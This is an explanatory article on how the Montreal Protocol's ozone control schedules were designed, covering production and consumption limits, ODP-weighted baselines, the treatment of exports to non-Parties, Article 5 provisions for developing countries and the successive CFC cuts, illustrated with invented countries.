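# How the Montreal Protocol's control schedules were designed: baselines, weighted baskets and production transfers

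## What do the ozone schedules limit, and why both production and consumption?

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a treaty that limits how much of certain industrial chemicals each country may make and how much it may consume. Governments began signing it on 16 September 1987, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989. The treaty sets these limits in schedules. A schedule typically caps a country at its level from a past year, keeps that cap for a few years and then lowers it in steps.

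The first schedules covered eight chemicals. Five were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators and air conditioners, propelled aerosol sprays, expanded plastic foam and cleaned electronic parts. The other three were halons, which put out fires, notably in aircraft. The treaty later added other chemicals, including two families of CFC substitutes: HCFCs, which deplete ozone weakly, and HFCs, which do not deplete it but do warm the climate. Uses varied considerably between countries. McDonald (1989), in *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*, a study for the US Department of Energy, put aerosols at 53 per cent of the European Community's consumption of the two main CFCs in 1986. The United States had banned nearly all aerosol uses of CFCs in 1978, and Japan used almost half its CFCs for cleaning.

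CFCs are stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where a thin concentration of ozone absorbs much of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. There, this light breaks them apart and frees chlorine; halons release bromine as well. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, and a further reaction frees the chlorine to do this again, so one chlorine atom destroys many ozone molecules. Chemists proposed in 1974 that CFCs posed this danger. In 1985, as McDonald recounts, researchers announced a substantial loss of ozone over Antarctica, which instruments had recorded every southern spring from 1977 to 1984.

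A state that ratifies the Protocol becomes a Party to it. The European Community, now the European Union, also became a Party. Governments negotiated the treaty under the auspices of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), and every country has since ratified it (UNEP, 2018). Article 5 gives later deadlines to developing countries that consume little per head, which are therefore called Article 5 Parties. In the 1987 text the threshold was 0.3 kilograms per head a year, and a country below it could delay each limit by up to ten years. These countries accounted for little of the world's consumption. UNEP's *Report of the Secretariat on the Reporting of Data by the Parties* (1991) estimated world consumption in 1986 at about 1.17 million tonnes, of which developed countries accounted for 88 per cent. The United States alone consumed 28 per cent and the European Community 27 per cent.

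### What the treaty counts

The CFC and halon schedules limit production and consumption, although emissions do the harm. According to McDonald, less than 2 per cent of the chemicals escapes during manufacture, and most of the rest escapes later, during use, testing and disposal, from equipment whose owners are too numerous and scattered for any government to monitor. The negotiators therefore chose quantities that a government can measure at the factory and the border.

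Article 1 of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, in its amended form, defines two of them:

- Production is the amount made, minus the amount destroyed by methods that the Parties have approved, minus the amount used up as feedstock in making other chemicals.
- Consumption is production plus imports minus exports.

The 1987 definition of production subtracted only destruction; the feedstock exclusion came later. Recycled material does not count as production in either version.

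The word "consumption" is slightly misleading, because the formula measures the new supply a country keeps in a year, not the amount it uses. A drum of CFC-12 sitting unused in a warehouse on 31 December counts as consumed. The formula also covers only bulk chemicals, because the definition of a controlled substance excludes anything already inside a manufactured product. If a country fills refrigerators with CFC-12 and exports them, that CFC-12 counts toward its own consumption and not the buyer's.

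UNEP's text of *Article 3* sets out how to convert tonnes into the "calculated level" to which the limits apply. Each Party multiplies its tonnage of each chemical by that chemical's ozone depletion potential (ODP), which is the ozone loss a kilogram causes relative to a kilogram of CFC-11. It then adds up the results, in ODP tonnes, within each group of chemicals.

Norland, an invented country, deals only in CFC-113, whose ODP is 0.8. In one year its factories make 10,000 tonnes. An approved incinerator destroys 200 tonnes, and a chemical plant uses up 800 as feedstock. Traders import 1,000 tonnes and export 4,000.

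| | Tonnes of CFC-113 | Calculated level (ODP tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Production: 10,000 − 200 − 800 | 9,000 | 7,200 |
| Imports | 1,000 | 800 |
| Exports | 4,000 | 3,200 |
| Consumption: 9,000 + 1,000 − 4,000 | 6,000 | 4,800 |

*Article 2*, in the 1987 text that UNEP publishes, limits Norland's calculated production to a set percentage of its own past production, with some extra room, and its calculated consumption to the same percentage of its own past consumption. A country without factories has only the consumption limit to meet. Norland's production exceeds its consumption by 2,400 ODP tonnes, which are its net exports. Negotiators disagreed for most of a year about how to treat net exports.

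### Production or "adjusted production"

UNEP convened a working group of government experts, which met in Geneva in December 1986, in Vienna in February 1987 and in Geneva again that April. At the first meeting the European Community proposed a limit on the production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 by the existing producers, possibly at 1986 levels. The United States proposed to limit "adjusted production", which UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986) defines as bulk production plus imports, minus exports and the amount destroyed. Essentially the same quantity became "consumption" in the final treaty. Sweden wanted to control emissions and saw the American formula as an indirect way of measuring them.

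The Community's first argument was ease of enforcement. According to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987), the European Commission, the Community's executive arm, told the Vienna session that adjusted production was too complicated to implement effectively. The objection is understandable, because a handful of chemical plants is easy to count, whereas adjusted production also requires reliable figures for every bulk import and export. Later experience partly justified the worry. By April 1991 the treaty's secretariat had sent six requests for 1986 data, and UNEP reminded the Parties that nobody could determine a calculated level of consumption without complete figures for production, imports and exports. The Community's member states found it so hard to report their imports and exports individually that the secretariat asked them for production data only.

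In April the Commission also argued for leaving allocation to the market, according to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) on the third session. It reasoned that CFCs that were never produced could not be emitted, and that restricting supply would push every kind of user towards substitutes. The right to use CFCs was a scarce and shrinking resource, which it said market forces would share out most efficiently.

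That is a good argument against banning particular uses, such as aerosol cans, but a weaker one against limiting adjusted production, which also restricts total supply and lets users within each country bid for it. The two formulas differ in their effects between countries. If the treaty limits production alone, the producing countries hold all the rights, and a country without factories gets only what they choose to sell.

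Importers raised concerns about production limits early. In December one delegate, whose country UNEP does not name, warned that a freeze at 1986 production levels would create a "production monopoly for current producers". An expert from a developing country objected that a production limit would make it harder for countries that then imported CFCs, and might want to make their own, to do so. In February another expert warned that small countries could face higher prices or shortages if producing nations restricted exports to maintain consumption at home. Egypt called the American formula helpful and worth further study. UNEP reported that most of the experts who addressed the question in Vienna preferred to regulate emissions or adjusted production, but that only the Commission discussed whether its preferred method was feasible.

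### Reinstein's account of the compromise

Robert Reinstein, then an American trade official, negotiated the control article for the United States. In an oral history excerpted by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST), he describes the European proposal as a commercial threat. He recalls that Europe exported about 40 per cent of its output. Under a limit on production alone, Europe could have met its own needs by cutting exports as the limit tightened, which would have given it "a lock on the global market".

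The 40 per cent looks too high. According to the European Commission's *Statistical Factsheet* (2009), the Community made 442,567 tonnes of the five CFCs in 1986 and exported 134,309, or 30 per cent. Industry figures that a British minister gave to Parliament (Hansard, 1988) imply the same share for four of the five. Exports equalled 43 per cent of the Community's sales at home, and Reinstein may have remembered that ratio, but this is a guess.

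His argument still holds after the correction. If the treaty had cut production by 20 per cent and not limited consumption, the Community could have made about 354,000 unweighted tonnes of CFCs. It could have kept selling 310,000 tonnes at home, as it did in 1986, and exported the remaining 44,000, a third of its earlier exports. European users would not have had to give up anything until the cut reached 30 per cent. With a 50 per cent cut and no exports, sales inside the Community would have fallen by only 29 per cent.

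A second limit, on consumption, prevents the Community from keeping everything it makes. With production and consumption both cut by 20 per cent, it may make 354,000 tonnes but keep only about 249,000. The factories must export the other 105,000 tonnes or so if they make them at all. Nothing obliges them to do so, so importers have no guarantee of supply, but they are assured that producers cannot divert the exported share to their own users.

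Reinstein says that the idea of limiting both production and consumption came up over dinner and too much beer "down by the lake", with a friend from the Commission whom he knew from steel negotiations. The lakeside setting fits Geneva, where he attended his first session in April 1987. Neither man could propose the idea, because each had been told to stick to his side's formula. They asked Ingrid Kokeras of Sweden, who spoke for the countries of the European Free Trade Association, to propose it, and both then promised to take the suggestion home. By his account, Europe agreed fairly easily, but the US Environmental Protection Agency resisted, and he overrode it only during the final session in Montreal.

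This is one participant's recollection, given long afterwards by a man who had taken a side in the dispute. The meeting reports support the outline. In April a sub-group produced a revised formula that limited production and consumption separately, and UNEP recorded that the formula drew on proposals from Sweden and had wide acceptance. But in the same sentence UNEP named the European Economic Community as the other source of proposals, which fits poorly with the account of a Commission that could not be seen to change its position. The Commission had also openly told the full meeting that it was trying to find a compromise and could accept controls on imports as well as production, though it would have extreme difficulty going any further towards consumption control.

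Two months earlier, in Vienna, one expert had already called it essential to address both production and emissions, and had proposed basing the emission control on what each country used. So the dinner may have broken the deadlock, but the idea probably did not originate there.

The reports contradict Reinstein outright on one point, his memory that the developing countries were basically absent. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Kenya, Malaysia, Mexico, Nigeria and several others sent experts to the April session, and an Egyptian, Essam Hawas, chaired the sub-group that worked out the formula. Ghana's representative did complain of how few had come. There is little evidence to check Reinstein's account of the final struggle with the Environmental Protection Agency, because the documents that UNEP lists for the Montreal conference are a draft treaty, the Final Act and a list of participants, with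 no record of the debate.

Successive drafts gave consumption a larger role. The April formula began with a freeze on production and a separate freeze on imports, close to what the Commission had offered, and limited consumption only when the cuts began. UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987), from July, kept that order. The signed treaty dropped the import freeze and limits both production and consumption from the first control period, the twelve months over which a Party measures its level. In return, the Community's members may meet the consumption limits jointly, which largely met the Commission's April demand that the Community be treated as a single unit.

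The two measures soon diverged. In 1990 a British minister had to correct a statement that the United Kingdom had halved both its production and its consumption of CFCs, when only consumption had fallen that far. He explained that British factories were still exporting to trading partners that had not cut their own consumption as quickly (Hansard, 1990).

### Exports to countries outside the treaty

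Subtracting exports from a country's consumption works as long as the importing country adds them to its own. If Norland ships a tonne to another Party, the tonne counts toward the buyer's consumption, which is eventually subject to a limit. But if the buyer has not joined the Protocol, the tonne doesn't count toward any Party's consumption. A producing country could then meet its consumption limit by exporting to non-Parties, which could keep buying.

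The April formula left the Parties to decide, after the treaty's entry into force, how to count exports to non-Parties. The July draft included an outright ban on these exports, in square brackets to mark disagreement. The signed treaty has an accounting rule instead. From 1 January 1993, a Party may not subtract exports to non-Parties when it calculates its consumption.

Suppose that 1,500 of Norland's 4,000 exported tonnes go to a non-Party. Before 1993 its consumption is 6,000 tonnes, or 4,800 ODP tonnes. From 1993 it may subtract only the 2,500 tonnes that went to Parties:

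9,000 + 1,000 − 2,500 = 7,500 tonnes, or 6,000 ODP tonnes

Norland's calculated consumption has risen by a quarter, although its users have received no more CFC-113 than before. If its limit is 4,800 ODP tonnes, it must cut its calculated consumption by 1,200 ODP tonnes. It can stop making the 1,500 tonnes, sell them to a Party instead, or keep selling them to the non-Party and supply its own users with that much less.

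For an exporter at its consumption limit, each tonne sold to a non-Party uses up a tonne of the allowance, while sales to Parties use up none. A buyer in a non-Party therefore has to outbid Norland's own refrigerator makers unless its country ratifies. This served an aim the United States had stated in April 1987, to make it unprofitable for countries to stay out. The rule has much less effect on an exporter well below its limit, which can sell to non-Parties until it reaches that limit.

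McDonald says the treaty also banned exports to non-Parties from the same date, but the 1987 text applied that ban only to Article 5 Parties. Industrial exporters faced only the accounting rule until a 1990 amendment extended the ban to them. Every country has now joined, so the accounting rule no longer applies to any exports of CFCs or halons.

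## How were the baselines chosen?

A baseline sets a country's future allowance according to its past use, which economists call grandfathering. When the treaty freezes consumption at the 1986 level, a country that consumed 100,000 ODP tonnes in 1986 may continue to consume that much, while a country with the same population that consumed 5,000 is limited to 5,000. Later cuts reduce both allowances by the same percentage, so the first country's allowance remains twenty times the second's until both reach zero. A worldwide freeze at 1986 levels would have left the United States and the European Community with 55 per cent of the permitted total, their share of consumption that year.

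Negotiators find this convenient because no country has to cut immediately and nobody has to agree on what a fair share would be. But newcomers start with almost nothing, and countries that acted early get no credit for it. The Community could meet much of a 50 per cent cut by giving up CFC aerosols. The United States had already banned most of these in 1978, so its users had to make their cuts in refrigeration, foam and cleaning.

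### Other ways to share out the chemicals

Canada proposed a different method in October 1986, before the working group first met. Its text, in UNEP's *Draft Protocol on Chlorofluorocarbons or Other Ozone-Modifying Substances* (1986), begins with a global emission limit, the amount the world could release each year without irreversibly harming the ozone layer. Canada provisionally suggested a limit of 812,000 ODP tonnes. The Parties would divide a quarter of this among countries by population and three quarters by gross national product (GNP), using 1983 figures for both.

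Suppose that a rich country has 5 per cent of the world's people and 30 per cent of its GNP, roughly the position of the United States at the time. Its share of the limit is

0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 30% = 23.75%

or about 193,000 ODP tonnes. A poor country with 15 per cent of the people and 2 per cent of the GNP gets 5.25 per cent, or about 43,000 ODP tonnes. The rich country still receives nearly 14 times as much per head. Even so, the United States consumed about 330,000 tonnes in 1986, so on these rough figures it would have had to cut by around 40 per cent to reach its limit.

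The Soviet Union wanted to allocate CFC consumption by population alone. UNEP's *USSR Proposal for Article II* (December 1986) sets a world limit on the production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 and uses it to calculate each country's maximum consumption according to its population. Developing countries would be exempt, so the industrial countries would have divided the limit among themselves by population. The Soviet Union, with about 280 million people, would have received a larger allowance than the United States, with about 240 million.

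At the Vienna session in February 1987, Egypt argued for a "red line", a safe global limit that would be used to set a limit for each country. According to UNEP, a paper before the working group on developing countries explained that countries above their line would freeze and then cut, while those below it could receive a larger quota. One expert wanted national limits to depend on a country's size and population, regardless of how industrialized it was.

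The chairman of the talks, Winfried Lang of Austria, also asked the experts in Vienna which past production figure the controls should start from. Almost all favored current production, meaning the 1985 or 1986 level. One suggested a three-year average, which would dilute the effect of an unusual year. Another thought any convenient year would do, since the scientific calculations were imprecise. A third preferred a figure significantly below current levels.

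Each limit is a percentage of the baseline, so cutting every country's baseline by a tenth has the same effect as cutting every percentage by a tenth. The choice of baseline year is more contentious than a uniform cut because it shifts allowances between countries. A later year favours countries whose use is growing, while an earlier year favours those that have already begun to reduce it.

Negotiators probably chose past use as the baseline because it required little of the countries whose agreement mattered most. Canada's formula needed a global limit that scientists could defend and a ratio of population to GNP that governments could accept. It would also have imposed large, unequal cuts on the heaviest users. The 1986 baseline needed only one year's production and trade figures from each country.

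### The baselines in force

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), as amended, sets the following consumption baselines. Production baselines mostly use the same years.

| Chemicals | Industrial countries | Article 5 Parties |
|---|---|---|
| The original CFCs and halons | 1986 | Average of 1995–97, or 0.3 kg per head if lower |
| Other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform (added in 1990) | 1989 | Average of 1998–2000, or 0.2 kg per head if lower |
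| Methyl bromide, a fumigant (added in 1992) | 1991 | Average of 1995–98 |
| HCFCs | 1989 HCFC level plus 2.8% of 1989 CFC level | Average of 2009–10 |
| HFCs | Average of 2011–13 plus 15% of the HCFC baseline (25% for a few countries) | Average of 2020–22, or of 2024–26 for some, plus 65% of the HCFC baseline |

A separate baseline determines how much industrial countries may produce to supply developing ones. Two minor groups of chemicals, the hydrobromofluorocarbons and bromochloromethane, have no baseline because their first limit was zero.

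The Parties chose baseline years for industrial countries after those years had ended. For instance, they chose 1989 in the early 1990s and 2011–13 in 2016. Most of the baseline years for developing countries were still in the future when the Parties chose them. The 1987 treaty, for example, named 1995–97 eight years in advance.

A past year is hard to manipulate as a baseline because firms can no longer increase their CFC production in it. When the Community suggested 1986 levels in the first week of December 1986, less than four weeks of that year remained. Firms could still misreport their production, because governments collected the figures afterwards. In December 1987, the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1987) gave firms 30 days to report their 1986 production, imports and exports.

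Many countries had no such figures. The treaty accepts "best possible estimates" where actual data do not exist. According to the *Report of the Executive Director of the United Nations Environment Programme* (UNEP, 1989), 70 countries and the Community had reported by the end of 1988. To work out world consumption, UNEP estimated figures for the rest. It sent each government its estimate and treated it as correct unless the government objected by 30 August.

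A future baseline year gives a country a reason to expand before the limit arrives. Under the HFC schedule for most developing countries, one extra tonne in one of the three baseline years raises the average by a third of a tonne. The permitted percentages for 2024 to 2044 add up to 16.4 times the baseline, so the country gains about 5.5 tonnes of allowance over the period. Averaging prevents a single unusual year from setting the limit, but an extra tonne in every baseline year still adds the full 16.4 tonnes.

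### The exception for plants under construction

Industrial countries also came close to having a future baseline. In the July 1987 draft, UNEP used 1986 throughout but noted that 1990 remained an option for the consumption limits. UNEP did not link this option to any country. The Soviet Union is the most likely sponsor, because its five-year plan ran from 1986 to 1990 and a 1986 baseline would have left out factories that the plan had already ordered.

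The signed treaty kept 1986 and made an exception for such factories. The Los Angeles Times, in *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*, listed it among the pact's loopholes, explaining that the Soviet Union could complete the CFC plants it was building. The treaty itself names no state. As UNEP gives the text of Article 2, paragraph 6, a Party may add the output of new factories to its 1986 production on these conditions:

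- The Party does not operate under Article 5.
- The factories were under construction or under contract before 16 September 1987.
- National legislation had provided for them before 1 January 1987.
- The Party completes them by 31 December 1990.
- Their output does not raise its consumption above 0.5 kilograms per head a year.

The Party must also notify the secretariat by the time it adds the production. Both cut-off dates for starting a plant fell no later than the day of signing, so no government could qualify by ordering a factory after the Protocol was signed. For the Soviet Union, the ceiling of 0.5 kilograms per person came to about 140,000 ODP tonnes a year.

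But that ceiling applies to consumption, and exports reduce consumption. UNEP acknowledged in 1989 that a country could use the exception to produce more for export, including to non-Parties. UNEP's executive director replied that signing or ratifying a treaty obliges a state not to defeat its purpose, citing Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A working group of experts accepted this argument, but it was rather weak because Article 18 covers the period before a treaty binds a state. The 1990 export ban dealt with sales to non-Parties more directly.

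### The rule for developing countries

Article 5 combines a future baseline with a ceiling per head. For the original CFCs, a developing country's consumption baseline is its average for 1995–97 or 0.3 kilograms per head, whichever is lower. For a country of 50 million people, the ceiling is

50,000,000 × 0.3 kg = 15,000,000 kg, or 15,000 ODP tonnes

| Average consumption, 1995–97 (ODP tonnes) | Per head | Ceiling (ODP tonnes) | Baseline (ODP tonnes) |
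|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 0.24 kg | 15,000 | 12,000 |
| 18,000 | 0.36 kg | 15,000 | 15,000 |

If the country's average use was 12,000 ODP tonnes, that average is its baseline. Consuming more in those years could have raised the baseline by at most 3,000 ODP tonnes. If its average use was 18,000, its baseline is limited to 15,000. Article 5 also forbids these countries to exceed 0.3 kilograms per head in any year, so the country has broken that rule, and the ceiling stops it from gaining a larger allowance from the breach.

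The ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per head left a lot of room for consumption to grow. World consumption in 1986 was a little over 0.2 kilograms per head, and the July draft had included options to admit only countries below 0.1 or 0.2 kilograms. China and India together had about 1.9 billion people in 1987. At 0.3 kilograms per head, they could have consumed some 570,000 ODP tonnes a year, close to half of world consumption in 1986.

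The original rule mentioned only past consumption. In September 1997 the Parties added a production baseline for the original CFCs and halons, using the same years and per-person ceiling as for consumption (UNEP, *Annex I*, 1997). Less than four months of the 1995–97 period remained, so producers had little time to respond, although they might have guessed that the Parties would reuse the consumption years. *Adjustments agreed at the Ninth Meeting of the Parties* did the same for the chemicals added in 1990, whose baseline years of 1998–2000 had not yet begun.

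In 2007 the Parties moved the HCFC baseline for developing countries to earlier years. These countries were originally to freeze HCFCs at their 2015 level, according to EPA's *Montreal Adjustment*. *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol with regard to Annex C, Group I* replaced that level with the average of 2009 and 2010. This gave a country that wanted to raise its baseline about three years to do so rather than eight.

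### Adding the old chemical to the new one's baseline

Past use was a less suitable baseline for HCFCs and HFCs than for the first CFC limits, because both were substitutes whose use was rising as the treaty drove users away from older chemicals. A baseline based only on past HCFC use would have given a small allowance to a country that still relied on CFCs, making it harder for that country to switch.

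For industrial countries the Parties therefore added a fraction of past CFC use. Eastmark, another invented country, consumed 150 ODP tonnes of HCFCs and 10,000 ODP tonnes of CFCs in 1989. Its HCFC consumption baseline is

150 + 2.8% × 10,000 = 430 ODP tonnes

The extra 280 ODP tonnes allow about 5,100 tonnes of HCFC-22, a common refrigerant, because its ODP is only 0.055. If Eastmark's CFCs were all CFC-11 and CFC-12, which have an ODP of 1, that much HCFC-22 could replace about half of them by weight. Like the CFC limits, the formula grandfathers past use, so a country that had cut its CFCs before 1989 gets a smaller HCFC allowance.

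The production baseline is the average of the consumption figure just worked out and the result of applying the same formula to production. If Eastmark made 250 ODP tonnes of HCFCs and 15,000 of CFCs in 1989, the formula gives 250 + 420 = 670 for production, and its production baseline is (430 + 670) ÷ 2 = 550 ODP tonnes. Averaging moves the production limit closer to domestic consumption, which lowers it for net exporters such as Eastmark and raises it for producing countries that import more than they export.

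The Parties added HFCs to the treaty in 2016 through the Kigali Amendment. Du Toit (2024), in *Strengthening the Global Regulation of Hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol*, attributes the significant growth of these gases to the Parties' earlier actions under the treaty. The HFC baselines are measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which weight each gas by its global warming potential. They again include part of the baseline for the chemicals that HFCs were replacing.

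Take a developing country whose HFC consumption averaged 40 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2020–22, and whose HCFC baseline comes to 30 million in the same unit:

40 + 65% × 30 = 59.5 million tonnes

The country's HFC consumption can grow by nearly half before it reaches the baseline. Developing countries could consume 65 per cent of their HCFC baseline in 2020–22, the same share that is added to their HFC baseline. The baseline therefore equals the HFCs the country used plus the HCFCs it was allowed to use. A country that had already moved from HCFCs to HFCs still receives the full HCFC portion, so it has more room than it needs to replace the HCFCs it still uses.

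At Kigali, the Parties gave the later baseline years of 2024–26 to India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states (Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates). Article 5 names none of these countries and provides only that the Parties "may decide" to apply the later years to a Party. The last baseline year ends on 31 December 2026, ten years after the Parties chose it. The ten countries also add 65 per cent of their HCFC baselines, twice the 32.5 per cent that the treaty allows them to consume in 2025 and 2026.

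### Did countries inflate their baselines?

The incentive is clear from the arithmetic, but there is little evidence that anyone acted on it. The most direct evidence is a trade press article, China Chemical Reporter's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020), which describes refrigerant producers who sped up the construction of HFC plants to be ready before the 2020–22 baseline period and compete for larger quotas later. They had seen refrigerant prices rise significantly under the HCFC quotas, which made a future quota worth having.

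The magazine gives no tonnages, and building a plant early does not necessarily mean running it at higher output. The firms were also competing with one another for shares of a national quota, which they could have done even if China's total were fixed. But any extra production in the baseline years raised China's production baseline, and any of it sold at home raised its consumption baseline too.

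China's baseline was well above its later consumption. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, reports in *China's emissions of climate harming refrigerants* that the country consumed 769.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2023, or 85 per cent of its baseline. That implies a baseline of about 905 million tonnes. The 15 per cent that EIA gives as room for growth is a share of the baseline, equal to nearly 18 per cent of 2023 consumption. After the 10 per cent cut due in 2029, China could still consume about 6 per cent more than it did in 2023.

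EIA blames the way the treaty calculates the baseline, which it says "provides too much room for growth". It does not accuse China of padding its figures, and the gap alone would not prove that it had, because the HCFC addition creates spare room even if a country's firms ignored the baseline. Separating the two effects would require annual figures from before, during and after 2020–22, to show whether use rose unusually fast and then fell back.

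Some evidence for HCFCs points the other way. ACR Latinoamérica's *Recent trends in global emissions of HCFCs and HFCs*, a trade-press summary of a study, reports that world HCFC emissions stayed between 0.76 and 0.79 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year from 2007 to 2012. The study credited the 2007 decision with helping to restrain emissions before the limits took effect. But emissions are a poor test of how much factories produced in a particular year, because an air conditioner can hold its refrigerant for years before leaking it. A large rush to produce in 2009 and 2010 might not have shown up in these figures by 2012.

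Growth in a baseline year can also be legitimate. The negotiators of 1987 meant developing countries to have room to grow, partly to encourage them to join. According to UNEP, the working group on developing countries agreed in Vienna that equity in the control measures would encourage more countries to adhere to the protocol. Argentina warned that leaving developing countries out of the system would encourage companies to build factories there. Lang reported an understanding that lower consumption in industrial countries would have to make up for any concessions.

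Governments also bargained over the HFC baselines. Before Kigali, 41 Parties had proposed four competing amendments. UNEP's *Updated consolidation of the amendment proposals submitted by parties* (2016) records that negotiators listed each group's preferred baseline years, freeze date and first cut in a single table. A government could then accept an earlier freeze in exchange for baseline years that suited it better.

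The generous baseline was not enough to bring in China and India, the two largest developing countries, though the Protocol's universal membership is consistent with the view that room for growth persuaded countries to join. India stayed away from the Montreal conference, and China did not sign there, although the treaty already offered both the 1995–97 baseline and the ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per head. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the Parties had agreed to set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs of complying.

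## How do the freeze and the later cuts work?

Once a country has a baseline, the rest of its schedule consists of dates and percentages. The 1987 treaty gave industrial countries three successive CFC limits. Governments tightened the schedule in London in June 1990 and again in Copenhagen in November 1992. The rules now in force are in UNEP's *Article 2A*, and UNEP's *Annex A* lists the dates for developing countries. The table shows when each limit begins.

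| CFC limit (% of baseline) | Signed in 1987 | Agreed in London, 1990 | Now in force | Article 5 Parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (freeze) | July 1989 | July 1989 | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| 80 | July 1993 | – | – | – |
| 50 | July 1998 | January 1995 | – | January 2005 |
| 25 | – | – | January 1994 | – |
| 15 | – | January 1997 | – | January 2007 |
| 0 | – | January 2000 | January 1996 | January 2010 |

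Each limit lasts until the next one begins. Suppose Norland's baseline for consumption is 4,800 ODP tonnes. Under the 1987 schedule, it could have consumed that much each year until mid-1993, then 3,840 a year until mid-1998, and 2,400 a year from then on. The schedule now in force allowed it 4,800 a year until the end of 1993, 1,200 a year in 1994 and 1995, and none from 1996 on.

Developing countries follow the London schedule ten years late. The Copenhagen meeting brought the industrial countries' final date forward by four years but did not change the developing countries' date, so the gap grew from ten years to fourteen.

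### What the freeze and the steps are for

The freeze is the mildest limit, but it requires most of the administrative work. A government needs its 1986 figures, current figures for each chemical, and legal power over every producer and importer. Once it has these, a later cut only changes the limit it enforces. In 1990, before it faced any freeze, Venezuela began requiring importers and exporters to get authorization from its environment ministry.

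Parties were slow to complete their 1986 data. According to UNEP's *The Reporting of Data by the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1992), 29 of the 37 Parties outside Article 5 that owed data for 1986 had reported in full by August 1992. Spain's CFC consumption rose by 19 per cent in 1990, but UNEP could not tell whether this broke the treaty, because the European Community had not reported its members' joint total.

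A freeze also stops growth. The scientists who modelled the draft treaty for UNEP assumed that use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 would otherwise grow by about 3 per cent a year until 2000. At that rate, use would have been 23 per cent above its 1986 level by 1993 and 43 per cent above it by 1998. Relative to that trend, the 20 per cent cut of 1993 was a 35 per cent cut, and the 50 per cent cut of 1998 was a 65 per cent cut.

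Because the cuts have dates, industry knows when it will need substitutes. UNEP's *Final Report* (1989), on a meeting in Nairobi that prepared the London changes, includes an estimate that substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs. Some delegations, concerned about the cost to developing countries, objected that firms could sell the substitutes only if governments discouraged or prohibited CFCs. This also explains why chemical companies wanted dates. Without a scheduled cut in CFCs, a company that built a plant for substitutes might have found few buyers.

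Delegates in Nairobi disagreed about whether the schedule needed intermediate steps. Several wanted a gradual reduction. Others said they could stop using CFCs by a fixed date but that intermediate steps would disrupt their economies, especially where the state planned production or where users had already made large cuts before 1986. A single deadline lets each country choose its own path, but it also lets a country keep consuming at the frozen level until the last day and gives other governments no early sign that the country will miss the deadline.

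The economists who advised the Parties expected the first 50 per cent reduction to come mostly from changes in aerosols, flexible foam and solvents, and to cost little or nothing overall. They warned that a complete transition in much less than ten years would cost substantially more, because firms would have to scrap equipment early.

The gaps between steps leave time for review. Lang, who chaired the talks, said in April 1987 that the negotiators could not settle every detail of events ten or more years away. The treaty therefore requires the Parties to assess the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that. This puts one assessment before the 1993 cut and another between the 1993 and 1998 cuts.

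### The proposals of April 1987

Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, asked the April session for a much faster schedule than the one governments signed that September. According to UNEP, he proposed a freeze in 1990, then cuts of 20 per cent of the baseline every two years, reaching zero by 2000. Scientific reviews in 1992 and 1996 would assess whether further cuts were needed. Norway supported his plan. Sweden called it a declaration of intent that left other solutions open.

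The European Community offered a freeze within two years of the treaty's entry into force and one automatic cut of 20 per cent. Any further controls would depend on reviews held every four years. The Commission said this was the strictest control that the largest possible number of countries could accept, and that going further would be pointless if major producers refused to sign. Japan also warned that strict measures would lose support. Switzerland wanted an immediate freeze and a 50 per cent cut within five years.

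The United States proposed scheduled reductions until only limited uses without commercial substitutes remained. Lee Thomas, head of its Environmental Protection Agency, had earlier called for a 95 per cent cut in CFC production, the Los Angeles Times reported in *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*.

The figures below show the total consumption that each of these plans would have allowed a country from 1990 to 2000, as a multiple of its yearly baseline. The Community and Switzerland did not give exact dates, so the figures assume that the Community's cut would have begun in July 1993, like the treaty's, and Switzerland's in January 1994.

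| Schedule | Allowance for 1990–2000 (years of baseline consumption) |
|---|---|
| Community proposal | 9.5 |
| Treaty as signed | 8.75 |
| Swiss proposal | 7.5 |
| London schedule, 1990 | 6.45 |
| Tolba's proposal | 6.0 |
| Schedule now in force | 4.5 |

The signed treaty was closer to the Community's plan than to Tolba's. Five years later the Parties adopted a schedule that allowed a quarter less than Tolba had proposed.

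### Making the 50 per cent cut the default

By the end of the April session the governments had agreed on a 20 per cent cut, but not on whether a second cut should need another vote. A draft that Lang had written after the February session, reprinted in UNEP's *Ad Hoc Scientific Meeting to Compare Model Generated Assessments* (1987), gave two options. Under the first, a cut would take effect unless two thirds of the Parties decided otherwise. Under the second, it would take effect only if two thirds confirmed it.

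Tolba's April text tied the voting rule for a further cut to the date of that cut. The cut, of 30 per cent of the baseline, would come six years after entry into force if a majority voted for it, or eight years after unless two thirds voted against it. Countries that wanted the cut would have less certainty of getting it at the earlier date.

Under the signed treaty, the 50 per cent limit would apply from July 1998 unless two thirds of the Parties voting, representing at least two thirds of the Parties' total consumption, decided otherwise. The July draft had required the votes against the cut to represent only half of consumption, so the final conference made the cut harder to cancel.

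If 60 Parties vote, cancelling the cut takes 40 votes, so any 21 Parties can keep it in place. A smaller group can also do so if its members account for more than a third of consumption. If the cut had needed confirmation by two thirds, any 21 Parties could have blocked it.

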